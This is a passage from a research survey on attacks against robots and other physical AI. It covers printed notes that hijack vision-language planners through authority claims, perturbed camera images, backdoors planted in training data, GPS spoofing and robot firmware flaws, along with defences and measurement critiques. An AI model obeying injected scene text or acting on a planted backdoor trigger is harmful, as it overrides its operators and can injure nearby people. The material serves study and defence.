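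Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested printed notes more systematically. They photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked a model to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket. A note lay below the baskets. They used 20 hostile notes and one harmless greeting, three table layouts, three versions of the command and three models, with ten repeats of each combination:

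$$21 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 10 = 5{,}670 \text{ trials}.$$

An attack succeeded if the model's plan included the item and basket specified in the note. The table shows averages over the three commands.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| Claim of authority | 72% | 70% | 11% |
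| Contradiction of the command | 29% | 35% | 7% |
| All hostile notes | 27% | 29% | 5% |

The harmless greeting never changed the plan in the attacker's favour, so the content of the notes, rather than the presence of paper, caused the failures. But the overall rates depend on which notes are included. Without the five ordinary labels, which never worked, GPT-4o's rate would rise from 27 to 36 per cent.

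A more detailed command could make the robot more vulnerable. Notes with a new sorting rule never worked when the operator's command stated no sorting rule, but they succeeded 38 per cent of the time against Gemini when it did. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to replace.

The evidence is less varied than the 5,670 trials suggest. All of them come from 63 photographs, and the team used settings that make a model give nearly the same answer each time. Without the repeats, there are 567 combinations. The most relevant number for predicting how a model would respond to a new hostile note is probably 20, the number of hostile notes tested.

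Samarakoon and colleagues also searched the models' explanations for keywords. The explanation mentioned the note in 99.9 per cent of successful attacks, so the models had read the text and followed it. The team argues that Qwen resisted more attacks mainly because it attended less to the notes, and that it always complied when its explanation mentioned one.

The paper's figures contradict the second part of this argument. Qwen followed about 90 notes and explicitly rejected about 345, so it followed about a fifth of the notes it mentioned, compared with about 58 per cent for Gemini and 77 per cent for GPT-4o. A keyword search classifies explanations crudely, but these figures suggest that Qwen was also better at rejecting notes it had noticed.

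Another benchmark ranks similar models the other way round. In simulated tests by Li, Kang and colleagues, text placed in the scene succeeded 75 per cent of the time against Qwen3-VL and 59 per cent against GPT-4o. Their attacks used automatically refined text and aimed for harmful behaviour, and the robot had no user instruction for the text to override. The version of Qwen may also have been different. A developer who used only one of these benchmarks to choose a model could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

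### Altered camera images

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, measured dangerous movements instead of dangerous plans. They argue that a robot can stop or fail its task without doing anything unsafe. Their benchmark has nine tasks for a simulated Franka Panda arm, with rules based on ISO/TS 15066, a safety standard for robots that work alongside people.

For the most serious grade of violation, called critical, the rule concerns the distance between a person and a robot holding a dangerous tool:

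$$\lVert x_t^{\text{robot}} - x_t^{\text{person}} \rVert > T,$$

where $x_t$ is a position at time $t$ and $T$ is the minimum safe distance. The simulator can check this rule automatically because it knows both positions.

At each step, a separate model chooses a direction that would bring the arm closer to a violation, and the attack makes small changes to the camera image to push the arm that way. Huang and colleagues tested two small control models, Baku and ACT, on 20 sequences per task. The table averages the three tasks in each grade.

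| Grade | What counts as a violation | Baku | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A dangerous tool gets too close to a person | 83% | 60% |
| Dangerous | The arm or an object moves too fast, or the gripper releases too early | 60% | 43% |
| Risky | The robot hits something it should not touch | 53% | 47% |

Averaging the two models' results gives 72, 52 and 50 per cent for the three grades. The paper's introduction gives 52, 67 and 50 per cent, which would mean the attack worked best in the middle grade. The task-by-task results are probably more reliable, but the discrepancy makes it hard to say which kind of violation is easiest to cause.

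The results also don't include a violation rate for runs without an attack. If ACT sometimes moves a cup too fast even with unaltered images, some of the violations aren't due to the attack. The missing rate matters less where the attack succeeded every time, as it did against both models in the task of opening a box with scissors.

ANNIE used about 2,160 of its 2,400 sequences, or 240 per task, to train the model that guides the attack. These sequences pair what the robot saw with a direction and strength for pushing it towards a violation. That makes them less useful to defenders, who would need the safe movement instead to train a robot to resist, though the simulator could probably supply it.

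The main results are for an attacker who has full access to the robot's model and can alter images on their way to it. When Huang and colleagues designed the altered images with a substitute model, the success rate against ACT fell from 50 to 10 per cent. Continuous access to the images seems to matter less. In one scenario, altering about one image in three worked as well as altering all of them, so a record should mark which images the attacker changed.

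The team also applied the attack to recorded sequences and replayed them on a real arm holding a knife. In four of ten trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and approached them. With so few trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 12 to 74 per cent. The arm did not respond to new camera images during the replay, so the test is evidence that a real arm can carry out the dangerous movement, but not that the attack would keep working on a robot that does respond to them.

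### Poisoned training data and a comparison across models

*BadVLA* (2025) plants its backdoor during training and uses a visual trigger to make the robot go off course, but the attacker doesn't choose what the robot does next. Other backdoors target the language model that plans a robot's task. Liu, Guo and colleagues list one that uses words, scenarios or inserted knowledge, so a record of it would need to include the text the planner received and the plan it produced.

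*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared backdoors with other attacks on the same three VLAs. Li, Zhao and colleagues point out that most earlier studies had tested only OpenVLA, and only in simulation. They also introduced BackdoorVLA, a backdoor that makes a robot perform a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. To plant it, they altered 4 per cent of the training demonstrations by adding an object to the images and a word to the instruction, and replacing the correct movements with the attacker's.

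The table gives attack success rates averaged across the four suites of the Libero simulator. The attacks have different goals, so the figures can be compared within a row but not always within a column.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Goal | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGCG | Instruction | Arm stays still | 79% | 7% | 0% |
| FreezeVLA | Camera image | Arm stays still | 95% | 73% | 60% |
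| TMA | Patch in the camera's view | Task fails | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| BadVLA, with an object as trigger | Training data | Task fails | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| BackdoorVLA | Training data | Arm performs the attacker's sequence | 75% | 52% | 48% |

Results from OpenVLA alone would have been very misleading for attacks on the instruction and the image. RoboGCG worked 79 per cent of the time against OpenVLA and never against pi0-fast. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute such differences to how the models represent movements. OpenVLA sorts each part of a movement into one of 256 bins, while pi0-fast uses a more complex code. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways. These results suggest that attacks on VLAs can depend on the exact model as much as physical attacks often depend on the exact sensor.

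BackdoorVLA's results are also relevant to how closely robot attacks resemble text attacks. A word alone triggered the attacker's sequence 67 per cent of the time, an object alone 46 per cent, and both together 58 per cent, so adding the object to the word made the attack less reliable.

Three of the attacks were also tested on a real Franka arm controlled by pi0-fast. The patch made the robot fail its task in 42.5 per cent of attempts. TabVLA, a backdoor meant to make the robot open its gripper, succeeded in 20 per cent, and BackdoorVLA in 50 per cent. Li, Zhao and colleagues write that the real results are lower than the simulated ones, but for pi0-fast this is true only of TabVLA, which succeeded 94 per cent of the time in simulation with a visual trigger. The patch did better on the real arm than in simulation, and BackdoorVLA did about equally well. The real tasks also differed from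 the simulated ones, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the simulator.

The patch may have had little or no effect. The attack's success rate counts every failed task, including those the robot would have failed anyway. The real robot with BackdoorVLA installed failed 40 per cent of its tasks when the trigger was absent, almost the same as the 42.5 per cent failure rate with the patch. The two tests used differently trained versions of the model, so the comparison isn't exact. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary failures make this kind of success rate hard to interpret.

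The paper reports 200 real-world trials but doesn't make clear whether this is the total or the number per attack. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the patch would be about 36 to 50 per cent with 200 trials per attack, or about 27 to 59 per cent with 40, and both ranges include 40 per cent.

### What the sets record

The table compares the sets on three things that a hostile prompt can't supply. A dash means the available description doesn't settle the point.

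| Set | Real sensor readings | Executed motion | Measured physical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJailBench | Yes, 500 of 590 images | No | No |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Yes, 63 photographs | No | No |
| CHAI | Yes, in the test on a real vehicle | – | – |
| ANNIE | Mostly simulated, plus recordings for ten real trials | Simulated, plus ten replays on a real arm | Distance, speed and contact in simulation |
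| AttackVLA | Simulated and real camera images | Simulated and real | Whether the robot completed its task, stayed still or followed the attacker's sequence |

Four of the five sets clearly include real camera images, and the fifth, ANNIE, has a few from its hardware test. Only ANNIE and AttackVLA clearly include executed motion, and most of that is simulated. ANNIE has the most detailed physical outcomes, but they come from a simulator. The sets therefore provide mainly camera images and model decisions, with very little data on real contact, force or damage.

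Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend reporting two success rates, which would make this limitation easier to see. The first is the share of trials in which the attacker's goal appears in the robot's plan, and the second is the share in which the robot achieves that goal. Dividing the second by the first gives a rough estimate of how often the robot carries out a bad plan. For example, if the attacker's goal enters the plan in 60 of 100 trials and the robot achieves it in 15, the ratio is 25 per cent.

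RoboJailBench and the study of printed notes don't measure the second rate, because no robot moves in either. ANNIE and AttackVLA measure movement but not the first rate. Many VLAs go straight from images and instructions to movements, so there may be no written plan to check. A trial on a robot with a separate planner could measure both rates.

The survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues misclassifies two studies. It lists the study of printed notes as a test on a real robot, although that study used only photographs, and it lists AttackVLA as simulation, although part of it used a real arm. The two errors cancel out in the survey's total for real robots, but anyone using the list to find recordings of motion would pick the wrong study.

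### Growth in attacks on text and images

One explanation for the remaining shortage is that researchers have mostly studied attacks that resemble text or ordinary images. The survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues provides a way to check this, because its appendix labels the parts of a robot involved in each of the 58 attack studies. The table counts studies with at least one label for instructions, stored or retrieved text, text and objects in the scene, or sensor input.

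| Year | Attack studies | Studies involving instructions, text or sensor input |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 21 | 17 |
| 2026, to 15 August | 30 | 20 |

These categories account for 37 of the 51 studies from 2025 and 2026, or 73 per cent. The label "sensor input" mostly refers to pictures. Going by the short descriptions, only two of the 29 studies with that label clearly involve other kinds of sensor signal. *Phantom Menace* uses lasers and ultrasound, and the other study sends false information through vision, sound and LiDAR.

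The claim is therefore largely correct for this field, although the share fell from 81 per cent in 2025 to 67 per cent in 2026. With so few studies, the fall could be due to chance, but newer studies do go beyond prompts and pictures to include attacks on messages between robots, blocks of movements and the arm's starting position.

The survey can't test the claim for physical AI as a whole because it concentrates on robots that use large general-purpose models and so leaves out most research on laser attacks, satellite navigation and car networks. It also counts papers rather than recordings, although one paper might release thousands of attack sequences and another only a video.

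### Why these sets are useful

The strongest practical argument for these sets is that they are quick to run. At five minutes each on a real arm, the 5,670 trials with printed notes would have taken about 470 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks. Using photographs, the team could test three models on identical scenes without resetting the table. A developer could repeat the tests on the same scenes whenever a model changes.

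Photographs are also a reasonable test for this type of attack. The note affects the robot through words the model reads, so the attack should depend less on the exact camera than a laser or ultrasound attack does. In *Phantom Menace*, simulation predicted the results of attacks on spoken instructions much better than those of attacks on camera images. But a photograph can't show whether the robot would read the note from another angle or notice its mistake halfway through the task.

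The attacks are realistic for robots that take instructions in ordinary language, because an attacker needs only paper and access to the room. Some notes worked on models from different companies. A note that claimed to override the operator succeeded in 80 per cent of trials on average across the three models, and one that banned the correct basket succeeded in 67 per cent.

Samarakoon and colleagues used the same photographs to compare defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 0.3 per cent for Gemini but only to 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o. Covering all detected text before the image reached the model stopped every attack. That would suit a robot sorting fruit, but one handling medicine may need to read the labels. Testing this defence properly would require scenes with both hostile notes and text the robot needs for its work.

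## Attacks observed on deployed systems

Researchers staged the attacks on physical systems described so far. Real attackers have left a much thinner public record, except for interference with satellite navigation. Aircraft and ships encounter jammed or false navigation signals every day, mostly near conflict zones, and their position reports contain traces of this interference. The traces can show where and when it probably happened, but they almost never include the signal itself. For robots, the public record consists mainly of software flaws rather than attacks.

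### Counting interference in the air and at sea

IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects data that aircraft record automatically, so its figures don't depend on pilots filing reports. Its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 28.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Some of these losses may not be attacks, because solar storms and reflected signals can also cause them. The figures may also miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can keep working with a false position. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing.

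Counts of spoofing differ widely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them on approach to landing, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article. SkAI Data Services, which tracks interference through aircraft broadcasts, counted 59,447 cases that year in the Baltic region alone, up from 17,243 in 2024, according to Gazeta's *A guerra invisível que está confundindo sinais de GPS*. SkAI's Baltic count is about ten times EASA's total.

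The Aviation Week article also includes an estimate that spoofing is 50 times more frequent than reported. Multiplying EASA's count by 50 would give about 820 incidents a day. SkAI's founder gives a similar figure of around 900 affected flights a day in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026). But his figure is worldwide and covers GPS interference in general. The 50-fold estimate may also come from comparing reports with counts like his, so the similarity is only weak evidence for it.

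Whether spoofing is increasing depends on the measure. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, found that the number of spoofing events was growing, but that the share of flight time affected fell between 2024 and 2025. They suggest that less spoofing in Israel may explain the fall. A war can also change the figures within weeks. According to SkAI, spoofing affected 99 flights in the Persian Gulf in February 2026 and 5,381 in March, after the US and Israel attacked Iran.

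At sea, the maritime intelligence company Windward counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, involving 124,235 vessels, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026). A monitoring station on the Danish island of Bornholm registered 11 cases of jamming and spoofing in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 30 so far in 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026). The two counts are compatible because the station covers one place. If the station kept the signals it received, its 30 cases could be more useful for training than thousands of Windward's.

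### Inferring an attack from position reports

Aircraft regularly broadcast their position and altitude, along with two ratings of how reliable the position is. Ships broadcast similar reports through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). An AIS position report is 168 bits long and includes the ship's identity, position, speed and heading. Neither kind of report contains the satellite navigation signal or shows whether someone was interfering with it, so researchers have to look for impossible movements to detect interference.

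Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for ships that appeared to be on land, to travel faster than 60 knots or to be more than 5 km from their predicted position. They counted an episode only if at least 70 per cent of the reports in a half-hour window were abnormal. They then grouped episodes that affected many ships in the same area and found 31 hotspots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing.

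One hotspot was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident. The same pattern had appeared there in January, so existing archives can contain evidence of attacks that nobody has noticed yet. But the method is better at detecting crude attacks, since a spoofer who moved a ship's apparent position by a few hundred metres would stay well below the 5 km threshold. The researchers also had no independent record of the ships' true positions.

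Requiring several ships to be affected doesn't remove every false alarm. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) counted a potential event only if the reported positions of at least two ships jumped from the same area, typically within 10 km of each other, to almost the same point, typically within 10 m. Their software still flagged ships around Amsterdam in a pattern that seemed to recur daily and probably came from faults in the data. The team also notes that some data providers remove implausible positions before sharing their feeds, which could delete the evidence of an attack.

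Aircraft data has similar problems. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (Park, Lee and Son, 2026) examined 607 million ADS-B reports from Northeast Asia. During five weeks when an official notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS near Incheon, a simple speed test flagged 54,309 reports. Many apparent jumps in position can come from badly synchronised clocks in the ground receivers. After comparing each position with the rest of the aircraft's track, the team kept 3,065 reports.

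In more than 99 per cent of these 3,065 reports, the aircraft's own reliability ratings were still high. A monitor that relied on the ratings would have missed nearly all of them. The team selected reports in which the position jumped, and jamming can lower the ratings without causing a jump, so this percentage doesn't apply to all interference.

Park and colleagues found 250 clusters of affected aircraft while the notice was in force and none in the four weeks before it. This is good evidence that their method detects real interference, but the notice can't confirm any single cluster. A model trained on these clusters would learn from labels that another algorithm inferred and could easily copy that algorithm's mistakes.

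### Why the raw signals are missing

Flight recorders store much more data than an aircraft broadcasts, but far less than a raw radio recording would contain. According to ICAO's *Analysis of GPS signals interference based on QAR data* (2021), China's aviation regulator was processing more than 150 gigabytes of recorder data from over 16,000 flights a day, or about 9 megabytes per flight. At the rate of the TEXBAT recordings, 9 megabytes would hold less than a tenth of a second of raw signal, and a two-hour flight would need 720 gigabytes.

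Researchers can record the raw signal in flight with their own equipment. Osechas (2022) describes a test flight that used a separate radio recorder connected to an experimental antenna. Airlines have little reason to install this on every aircraft, because pilots need a reliable position rather than stored radio samples.

Access is another obstacle. Researchers can use aircraft broadcasts collected by volunteer networks, but recorder data mostly stays with airlines, regulators and industry programmes such as IATA's. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) still lists using aircraft logs after a flight as something to investigate. It also mentions work on a system in which receivers would broadcast their own interference status, which would provide better labels but not the signal itself.

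Pilots' reports can add what a crew saw and did. However, crews may be unsure at first whether they are dealing with interference or a fault in their own aircraft (Franklin, 2026, *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*). The president of an international pilots' federation told Hunt that false warnings were becoming normal. If pilots stop reporting routine interference, reports could fall even as attacks increase.

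### Using field records to build tests

Position reports can show which attacks are worth simulating. Romano and colleagues identified the false tracks that spoofed aircraft reported around the world, most commonly circles, and fed similar tracks into a flight simulator. In the tests with circles and polygons, the simulated aircraft crashed only if it calculated its heading from the false GPS position instead of getting it from an independent source.

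The tests are a useful example of turning field observations into closed-loop data, but the results may not apply to the aircraft that spoofers target. The simulator modelled an F-16 fighter, so the team had to make the circles larger and faster than most it had observed. The simulator also left out sensor errors and any cross-checking between sensors.

Staged outdoor trials can supply the missing signals and labels. In *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026), models classified interference with nearly 99 per cent accuracy within one test area but did substantially worse in another. Even well-labelled signals from one location may therefore not be enough to train a model for use in another.

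Records from airliners and ships are also of limited use to robot developers because people supervise these craft and can switch to other ways of navigating. The records show how receivers respond to interference, but not what a learned policy would do with a false position. Drone records would be more relevant, since drones are often the intended targets, but drones don't usually appear in these public feeds.

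### Disclosed flaws in commercial robots

In September 2025, researchers disclosed UniPwn, a group of flaws in four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The flaws affected the Bluetooth connection used to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, citing the researchers and the magazine IEEE Spectrum, explains that an attacker within radio range could take full control of a robot. An infected robot could then infect others nearby.

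VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain* gives a similar account and lists four entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities: CVE-2025-35027, CVE-2025-60017, CVE-2025-60250 and CVE-2025-60251. Recorded Future and VicOne sell security services and are describing other people's research, so the CVE entries and the original disclosure are better sources for the exact models and software versions.

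A CVE entry identifies a flaw and the products that have it, so a manufacturer can see what to repair. The entry contains no camera images, joint positions or motor commands, and it doesn't show that anyone used the flaw maliciously. To produce an adversarial record, a laboratory would have to carry out the attack on a robot and log what happened.

| Record | What it contains | What training data would still need |
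|---|---|---|
| Aircraft broadcast | Position, altitude and reliability ratings | Raw signal, true position and confirmed cause |
| Ship broadcast | Position, speed and heading | Raw signal, true position and confirmed cause |
| Flight recorder | Readings from many aircraft systems | Raw signal and confirmed cause |
| CVE entry | Description of a flaw and the affected products | The attack, sensor readings, commands and movements |

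Manufacturers may have some of the missing data. Recorded Future cites research that found Unitree's G1 humanoid sending sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without its operator's knowledge. If the robot sent only one snapshot each time, an attack lasting a few seconds would probably fall between snapshots. More frequent data might reveal the attack but would also intrude more on privacy.

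Counts of robot incidents can overstate the number of recorded attacks. VicOne says it has tracked more than 20 public security incidents and vulnerability disclosures involving physical AI in 18 months. The figure comes from a press release for a robot-hacking contest and doesn't separate incidents from disclosures, so it's unclear how many were attacks.

Some malicious attacks on robots have happened. Recorded Future mentions a hacker who remotely took over Ecovacs robot vacuums and made them shout obscenities and racial slurs. The hacker did not need to deceive the robots' sensors.

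### Rare attacks or missing evidence

Confirmed malicious attacks on the LiDAR or cameras of deployed machines are much harder to find. Recorded Future and VicOne illustrate the danger with research demonstrations, and the World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* describes altered traffic signs without naming an incident. None of the three set out to list every attack, so the absence of confirmed attacks from their accounts is only weak evidence that none have occurred.

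In a borderline case in 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They deliberately exploited how the cars respond to what they sense, but the cones were real, so the sensor data wasn't false.

The record may be thin because attackers have easier options, as the cones suggest. Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car with a laser requires special equipment and careful aim, and it affects one car at a time. A radio transmitter can mislead every receiver over a wide area, and armed forces have a strong reason to use one against drones. Someone who wants to disrupt a robot may also find it easier to exploit a Bluetooth flaw or block its path.

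The other explanation is that sensor attacks happen but nobody recognises them. Researchers can find GPS spoofing because it affects many craft at once and those craft broadcast their positions. The methods described above for ships and aircraft all require several victims, so they would filter out an attack on a single vehicle. A car that brakes for a phantom object may appear to have an ordinary software fault, and its recordings usually stay with the manufacturer or operator.

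A simple calculation shows how little an empty record may mean. Suppose there have been $N$ independent attacks, and each has a probability $d$ of becoming a confirmed public case. If there are no confirmed cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on the number of attacks is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{3}{d}.$$

An attack becomes public only if the vehicle saves the right data, someone recognises the attack, and the owner discloses it. If each step happened one time in ten, the probability $d$ that an attack becomes public would be 0.001, and a public record with no attacks would be compatible with up to about 3,000 actual attacks. If $d$ were 0.5, it would be compatible with up to about six.

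Rarity is the more plausible explanation for the lack of recorded LiDAR attacks, because laser attacks are costly and easier ones are available, but this judgement about attackers' motives is not based on measurements. Direct evidence shows that ordinary monitoring misses attacks on satellite navigation. It includes the high reliability ratings in Korea and the Red Sea pattern that appeared months before the grounding.

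An operator could test both explanations by secretly staging attacks on a few of its own vehicles at a closed site. If its analysts found 18 of 20 staged attacks in the normal logs, they could search the same kind of logs from ordinary driving. Finding no attacks in 10,000 unexplained hard-braking events would suggest that attacks caused fewer than about 1 in 3,000 of them. If the analysts found only one of the 20, finding no attacks in ordinary driving would be little evidence that attacks were rare, and the operator would need to store better data before searching. The search would also have to include collisions and near misses without braking, because a car may not brake for an object that an attack has hidden.

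## Training on attack data and building more varied sets

Few usable records of real attacks exist, so developers who want attack data mostly have to make it. This is worthwhile only if training on the data makes machines harder to attack. In simulation it does, at least against the kinds of attack in the training data. There is much less evidence that it protects against unfamiliar attacks, so a dataset's variety probably matters more than its size.

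### Training robot arms on camera attacks

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu and colleagues first tuned their four VLAs on clean demonstrations, then trained them further on the mixture described earlier, in which 30 per cent of the data had been altered by one of the six camera attacks. They tested the retrained models in the simulator under medium-strength attacks. The table shows task success averaged over the four task suites and, in the last two columns, also over the six attacks.

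| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 73.7% | 27.7% | 50.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 96.4% | 86.6% | 95.8% |
| pi0 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| pi0-fast | 85.5% | 85.8% | 82.0% | 84.2% |

OpenVLA gained the most, but it also had the most room to improve. Medium attacks had lowered the scores of pi0 and pi0-fast by less than 5 percentage points, so their small improvements are weak evidence for or against the training.

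Lu and colleagues write that performance on clean data fell by about 3 per cent on average, but their published results show an average fall of 1.4 percentage points. The 3 per cent figure is closest to the result for OpenVLA. Pi0's success rate on long tasks fell further, from 85.2 to 77.4 per cent.

The benefit of training also depended heavily on the attack. Under ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's success on the spatial tasks rose from 0.2 to 56.8 per cent. Under EM truncation, its success on the object tasks rose only from 0.6 to 3.4 per cent. Truncation removes a band of the image, and training cannot recover an object that was in that band. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a second camera and also receives the arm's own position, saw its success under truncation rise from 75 to 93 per cent across the four suites. The models differ in other ways too, but this fits the idea that training helps most when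 another sensor still has the missing information.

The retrained models were tested on the same six attacks they had trained on. Lu and colleagues describe the result as robustness to "out-of-distribution" perturbations, which is accurate only in the sense that the attacked images are unlike the clean data. The paper gives no results after training for strong attacks or for either microphone attack, and it reports no trial of the retrained models on the real arm. Most of the camera attacks that stopped the real arm had looked mild in simulation, so the simulated gains could shrink considerably on hardware.

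### An older warning about robots

Earlier research was much more pessimistic. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, argued that this kind of training can make a robot behave worse in ordinary use. They studied the strict form of adversarial training, which looks for the worst small change to every training example:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|<\varepsilon} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)\big).$$

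Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $\theta$ its adjustable weights, $x_i$ a training input, $y_i$ the correct response and $L$ a measure of error. The attacker may change the input by at most $\varepsilon$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error under the worst such change.

For a robot, the timing of errors matters as well as their number. Mathias Lechner, the lead author, gave an example in VentureBeat of two networks that each make ten decisions a second and get 5 per cent of them wrong, or about 30 a minute. One network might spread these errors out, so that each lasts a tenth of a second and does little harm. The other might make all 30 in a row, and a robot moving at 1 m per second would travel 3 m while acting on them.

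The team tested this on a wheeled robot that follows a person and obeys gestures. Its camera network misread two gestures over seven scenarios after ordinary training, and 18 after adversarial training that allowed each colour value to change by 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. For the separate LiDAR network that steered the robot, the team used a broader method that forbids driving forward for whole ranges of input, such as any scan with an obstacle within 20 cm. The ordinary network passed all seven scenarios, while networks retrained with increasingly strict rules passed five, four and none. But only the ordinary network could be fooled by a crafted scan into driving at an object 10 cm away.

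Lechner and colleagues also proved that, after such training, a network's average error is no larger inside the protected ranges than outside them. The proof assumes that training pushes the worst error inside the ranges below some limit and that the average error elsewhere stays above it, so the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. It describes where errors will be larger, but doesn't prove that training increases errors overall. The evidence for an increase comes from one robot in seven scenarios.

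A year later, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models with five newer techniques, including larger networks and better training procedures. They concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the improvements by an order of magnitude. In simulated driving, most of the normally trained models completed 200 runs in familiar seasons without leaving the road. None of the adversarially trained models could handle autumn and night scenes, which were missing from the training data.

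Their gesture results are more encouraging than this conclusion. The best normally trained network recognised 94.1 per cent of new clean images but only 0.8 per cent of attacked ones. The largest network, with the most advanced training, recognised 88.9 per cent of the clean images and 89.7 per cent of the attacked ones. With that network, the robot would be about five points less accurate on clean images but far more resistant to attack, and it would still exceed the 80 per cent accuracy on clean images that the team considers acceptable.

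These studies and *Phantom Menace* measure different things, which may explain why the reported drawbacks of this training differ so much. Lu and colleagues started from large pretrained models and trained on random samples of six simulated attacks, without searching for the worst case each time. The older work is still a good reason to test a retrained robot by letting it act in ordinary conditions that its training didn't include.

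### Tests with unfamiliar attacks

A stricter way to evaluate attack data would be to leave one whole type of attack out of training and then test the model on it. Several recent experiments hold out some of their data for testing, but not a whole type of attack.

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) retrained the part of OpenVLA that processes images, then tested the model against patches in the camera's view made by three methods. The original model had almost no resistance to patches from any of the methods, and the retrained model resisted them substantially better. However, resistance to patches made by a new method is little evidence that the model would resist lasers or ultrasound.

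*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) studies software that works out which areas around a vehicle its LiDAR can see. The team trained 12 models on clean or attacked versions of three datasets and tested each on all six versions, including those from datasets it had not trained on, for 72 combinations in all. This can show whether a defence carries over to other recordings, but the only attack is LiDAR spoofing. In one example, a model became very uncertain during spoofing even though it had never trained on attacks. Its map was wrong, but the uncertainty could have triggered an alarm.

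Because Lu and colleagues released their code, another team could train each VLA on five of the six camera attacks and test it on the sixth, holding out each attack in turn, which would take six training runs per model. It would be better, though, to hold out the laser colour strip and the EM colour strip together, because both leave horizontal coloured bands in the image. A model trained on one could do well on the other without having learned anything more general.

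Held-out tests can also reveal when training data teaches the wrong lesson, as pasted vehicles may have done for the LiDAR detectors in ATLAS.

### Simulation calibrated on hardware

A team can get more varied data by measuring each attack on a few real devices and simulating the rest. The earlier example needed 1,000 hours of hardware trials. Measuring each attack in one scene and simulating the other nine would cut that to 100 hours. The team should also measure a few of the simulated scenes on hardware to check that the simulation is right.

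This method can cover many scenes with little effort, but it misses attacks outside the range of the measurements. The strongest phantoms in ATLAS have up to 1,000 false points, while Zhang and colleagues cite a hardware study that injected 16,000 with electromagnetic interference. Because that attack is stronger and uses a different mechanism, a detector could resist every phantom in the benchmark and still fail against it.

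### Automatic search for dangerous scenes

Software can also search for failures that people might not think of. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, a different team from the one behind ATLAS, searched for places where an ordinary object would lead a robot arm to do something dangerous. The method adds one object to a scene, such as a knife or a wine bottle. It leaves the instruction, the camera images and the model alone. It looks for a starting scene $s$ that solves

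$$\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{the task remaining possible}.$$

The second condition matters because a robot that can't do its task might fail for uninteresting reasons.

The software first watches the robot do the task normally and notes where the gripper travels, closes or moves repeatedly up and down. It puts the object in one of these areas and runs the task again. If nothing dangerous happens, it moves the object slightly closer to the gripper's path and repeats this up to ten times. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it would also work on a commercial robot.

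People wrote the rules for what counts as harm. Some harms happen in a single moment, like knocking over a bottle. Others build up, like repeatedly hitting a bowl, or depend on the order of events, like turning on a stove and then putting a book on it. The team combined these patterns with four types of consequence to make ten groups, with 135 scenes in total.

The search triggered the intended harm in 64.9 per cent of trials with OpenVLA and 95.5 per cent with pi0.5, the most vulnerable of the six VLAs. In normal scenes, pi0 broke a safety rule only 0.5 per cent of the time, so the added objects caused the harm. In 36 to 64 per cent of all runs, depending on the model, the robot both completed its task and caused harm. A benchmark that recorded only task success would have missed the harm in these runs.

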